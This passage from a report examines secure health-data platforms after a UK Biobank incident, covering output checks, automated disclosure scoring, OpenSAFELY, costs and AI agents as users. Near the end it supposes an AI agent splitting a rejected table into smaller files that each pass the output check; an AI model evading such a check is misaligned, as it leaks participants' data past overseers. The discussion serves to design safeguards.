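A limit on file size would make it harder to smuggle data out. A 50-kilobyte file can hold about 400,000 yes-or-no answers, fewer than one per UK Biobank participant. But a genetic study can produce results for millions of variants, so geneticists would constantly need exceptions.

### People and programs as checkers

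Most secure platforms rely on human checkers who are independent of the project. *Trust without safeguards*, a BMJ article about UK Biobank, explains that researchers are not experts in disclosure risk, so someone else should decide what to release. Checkers can ask what a strange table means and suggest a safer version, but they get tired, and they can't see data hidden in a file's structure without tools for finding it.

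UK Biobank thinks it is too big to check everything by hand. Its oversight committee reported that doing so would take more than 80 full-time staff. UK Biobank's *“Airlock” Output Checking System* (2026), a call for bids to build an automated system, cites more than 20,000 publications, 5,000 of them in the past year, and calls manual checking "neither desirable nor feasible".

The cost is less extreme than that suggests. If each checker cost £50,000 a year to employ, 80 of them would cost £4 million a year, or about £140 for each of the 28,582 researchers whom UK Biobank emailed when it closed the platform. Recruiting and training the checkers would probably be harder than funding their salaries. They would have about three and a half working days of staff time for each published paper.

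One of the automated system's two main programs will apply rules to each file and score how much the file could disclose. The other will score how credible the researcher is, based on their history with UK Biobank. The system will combine the scores into a rating of green (release), red (refuse) or amber (unclear), and people will review the amber files. UK Biobank estimated the contract at £2 million, excluding the separate system that moves files in and out of the check.

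Suppose 80 checkers could each review 20 files a day, or about 350,000 a year in total, and 350 of those files contain participants' records. If such a system flagged 95% of the files with records and 5% of the harmless ones, it would send about 17,800 files a year to human reviewers, which four people could handle. But about 98% of the flagged files would be harmless, so the reviewers might start approving them by habit, and about 18 files with records would never reach a reviewer.

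Scoring researchers is the more doubtful part of the design. A good score would make an account more useful to anyone who borrowed it, as two people apparently did before the 2026 listings. Scores could also slow down newcomers and researchers at little-known institutions who have done nothing wrong, so UK Biobank should let people see and challenge their scores.

Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, aims to have the automated check working by early 2027, following a manual check with limited capacity. Under the detailed timetable in the UK Biobank committee's report, developers would finish the decision software later, between April and June 2027. UK Biobank also plans to replace the whole platform in 2028, so engineers will have to connect the check to a new system soon after they finish building it for the current one.

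### OpenSAFELY and code that runs out of sight

On most secure platforms, researchers can still scroll through individual records. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute developed a stricter platform, OpenSAFELY, for English GP records. Researchers write their code using randomly generated dummy data. The platform then runs the code on the real records, and the researchers see tables and charts but not the records themselves. Staff check these results before release, and OpenSAFELY publishes the code from every project.

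This prevents a curious researcher from looking up a neighbour, which ordinary platforms can only forbid and log. Publishing the code also lets outsiders see exactly which analyses each team ran on the data. The output check is still needed because a program can print patients' records as if they were results.

Research is harder when researchers can't see the real data, though. Real medical records contain errors that dummy data may lack, such as a prescription dated after the patient's death, and researchers may discover these only when the real analysis gives nonsensical results. The design also suits coded diagnoses and test results much better than doctors' notes, since people who study text usually need to read some of it.

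### What researchers lose

NHS England charges each OpenSAFELY project team £25,000 a year before tax. A large research group can include this fee in a grant application, but it would stop most doctoral students and most sceptics who want to check a single table. In 2026, applicants had to submit by 30 April for a decision by the end of May, so anyone who had an idea in May had to wait for another opportunity.

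Researchers on a platform can use only the software and computing power that its operator provides. When UK Biobank moved most research onto its platform in 2024, researchers abroad who worked with medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. UK Biobank then let some institutions continue to download data. Those exemptions kept the research going but left more copies of the data outside UK Biobank's control.

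Everyone on a platform also depends on the same operator and suppliers. UK Biobank's platform uses software from one American company, and its cloud provider donates credits for data storage. The closure in April stopped every project on the platform. Projects that still held older downloads could presumably continue, so the closure disrupted researchers who had moved to the safer system more than those who hadn't.

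Secure platforms also make it harder to check someone else's result. An outsider has to apply, complete the training and rerun the code on the same platform, where the operator may have replaced the software since the study. Publishing code, as OpenSAFELY does, helps, but readers can't run it on the real data themselves. However, a platform can keep the exact version of the data that a study used, which is more reliable than relying on the original team to keep its files.

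Slow or awkward systems can also undermine security. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) warn in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that such systems can push researchers towards workarounds such as keeping local copies and sharing files informally. Those workarounds are easiest for people who already have an old download.

### Which AI datasets fit

A secure platform works best when researchers need a lot of data but only have to take away a small result.

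| Dataset and use | What researchers take away | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records or genomes, to study disease | Statistics or a small predictive model | Good |
| Brain scans, to measure anatomy | Measurements summarised across patients | Good, if the platform has the right tools |
| Crime forum posts, to study offenders | Counts, but also quotations | Mixed |
| Chat logs, to study how people use AI | Counts by topic | Good |
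| Chat logs, to train a language model | The model | Poor |
| Hidden test questions, to compare models | A score | Good for models that anyone can download |

Secure platforms are poorly suited to training on chat logs because laboratories usually mix the logs with other data and train on thousands of their own chips. A laboratory would have to move its training code, its other data and perhaps an unreleased model onto the repository's computers, then ask to export the finished model. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each would be a 200-gigabyte file, far larger than the text of a million conversations, and nobody could inspect it by opening the file.

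The repository can keep test questions hidden by running a downloadable model on its own machines and releasing only the score. But if a company keeps its best model secret, the questions have to go to the company's servers, where it could store them.

Campaigners and researchers disagree about whether models trained on patient data should leave secure platforms at all. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers should test a model inside the platform and take away only the knowledge they gain, such as the finding that the steroid dexamethasone helps certain groups of patients. Other doctors can assess and challenge that finding. The report contrasts this with a project that trained a large model on NHS records. According to medConfidential, the team announced success, but none of its results had been checked for release before the project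 was paused for breaking the rules.

If that account is right, it's a good reason to distrust the announcement, but it doesn't settle what should happen to models in general. Researchers can report a finding about a steroid in a sentence, but hospitals that want to use a program to spot tumours in scans need the program itself. One compromise would be to keep the model on the platform and let hospitals send it new cases, with limits on the number and type of queries to make it harder to extract the cases it was trained on.

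### Whether platforms with output checks leak less

Output checks probably reduce leaks, but no study seems to compare leaks from similar datasets with and without them. Most of the support comes from how the systems work. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, an expert called the move to UK Biobank's platform, which doesn't allow downloads of participant-level data, "the most important change", because it corrects a weakness that came from relying on trust.

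Genomics England, which holds the genomes of NHS patients, provides a little direct evidence. Researchers can export results but not records from its platform, which it compares to a reading library. In *FOI request*, a reply to questions from the public, Genomics England stated that it had never had a breach that required it to inform the people affected. That is encouraging, but the law requires organisations to tell people only about breaches likely to put them at high risk. A leak of a small table of de-identified records might not qualify, and Genomics England can report only the breaches it discovers.

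Once its output check is running, UK Biobank could produce better evidence by comparing the number of leaks from newly approved projects with the number from older projects after the same length of time. Participants' codes differ between projects, so a new project's codes will never have existed outside the platform. If those codes turn up on GitHub, the records must have got past the check or been copied from somebody's screen, unless the project had permission to download.

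### How much control to require

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2 July 2026) sets expectations for organisations that hold human genomic data and receive UK government funding. It covers how they decide on applications, how researchers get access, and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. The Health Research Authority summarises the guidance as relying on secure platforms, controls on international access and security measures based on the Five Safes. Strict rules make sense for genomes because they are too large to send out easily and people can't change theirs after a leak. The guidance doesn't cover other sensitive data, such as chat logs.

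Inoue and Viberg Johansson want repositories to keep supervising researchers after approving them. Writing in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in September 2026, they call for reports on use, audit logs, controlled release of results and the power to suspend access during an investigation. Funders would require a plan for what happens to data after access begins, and the public could look up who is using the data and why. Such supervision would have helped UK Biobank, which had not obtained confirmation from hundreds of institutions that they had deleted old files. It would also cost money, and Inoue and Viberg Johansson acknowledge that institutions and countries differ in what they can afford.

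HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* calls for independent oversight and accreditation of secure platforms. An outside assessor might have asked why UK Biobank's platform had no output check. But the platform won't be ready for NHS England's accreditation until the end of 2027, according to UK Biobank's timetable.

Inoue and Viberg Johansson would give routine, low-risk uses a quicker review. They don't argue for downloads, but the same idea of proportion supports them for less sensitive data. Suppose a project with its own copy has a 1% chance of leaking it, and a platform would cut that to 0.1%. If the platform costs £25,000 for the project, it is worth the money only if a leak would do more than

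£25,000 / (0.01 − 0.001) ≈ £2.8 million

of harm. For a file of 400,000 people's diagnoses, that is about £7 each, which a leak could easily exceed. For a survey of 2,000 people's television habits, it is nearly £1,400 each, and few of them would suffer that much. The chances of a leak here are invented, and a shared platform could cost much less per project. But the difference between the two datasets is large enough that one rule for both would be a mistake.

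Downloads under an agreement are still reasonable for carefully anonymised surveys and for small datasets that would embarrass hardly anyone if leaked. They are also reasonable for collections that researchers can't use any other way, if the repository first removes the most dangerous material. If in doubt, the repository should start with a platform, since it can allow downloads later.

### AI agents as users

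Researchers increasingly delegate analysis to AI agents, which can write code, run it and decide what to try next. An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't sign a data use agreement, and it has no job or savings to lose if it breaks one. The obvious party to hold responsible is the person or institution that signed. UK Biobank's agreement already makes an institution answer for its staff and outside processors, so a university would find it hard to blame its software for a leak. A PhysioNet user who gave an agent access would also find it hard to blame the agent, but would have no university sharing the liability.

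If the agent's model runs on a company's servers, using it raises the same problem as pasting records into a chatbot. A model that runs inside the secure platform avoids this, but the platform then needs expensive chips, and the best commercial models may not be available there.

If an agent logs in with a researcher's account, the repository also can't tell from the log which of them opened a file. Repositories could give each agent its own login, tied to a named person, with access to fewer files and a way to switch it off. None of the agreements described so far lets an agent register as a user.

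*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, goes much further. It describes a kind of market in which agents and human scientists would trade resources, with systems to assign credit and track liability. Agents might carry reputations that others could verify cryptographically. According to the paper, AI scientists can't currently collaborate fully because there are no safe, compliant arrangements for exchanging what they learn from sensitive data.

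A verified reputation would help in choosing an agent, but it's a weak basis for trusting one with patients' records. The owner of an agent with a perfect history can change its instructions at any time, and a good reputation is no compensation for people harmed by a leak. Tomašev and colleagues also note, in discussing simulations, that autonomous agents are particularly good at finding unanticipated exploits. An agent told to get its results off a platform might split a rejected table into smaller files that each pass the check, even if nobody asked it to evade the check.

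Agents could also overwhelm the checkers. If each of UK Biobank's 28,582 researchers had an agent that requested ten files a day, 80 human checkers would each have to review more than 3,500 files a day. A daily limit on each person's requests, including those from their agents, would be an easy fix. It would also make people choose which results they need, leaving fewer overlapping tables that someone could combine to work out an individual's details.

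OpenSAFELY's design suits AI agents unusually well. An agent running on any company's servers can write and test code on dummy data without receiving any patient records. The platform then runs the code on the real records, and a person can check the results before the agent sees them.
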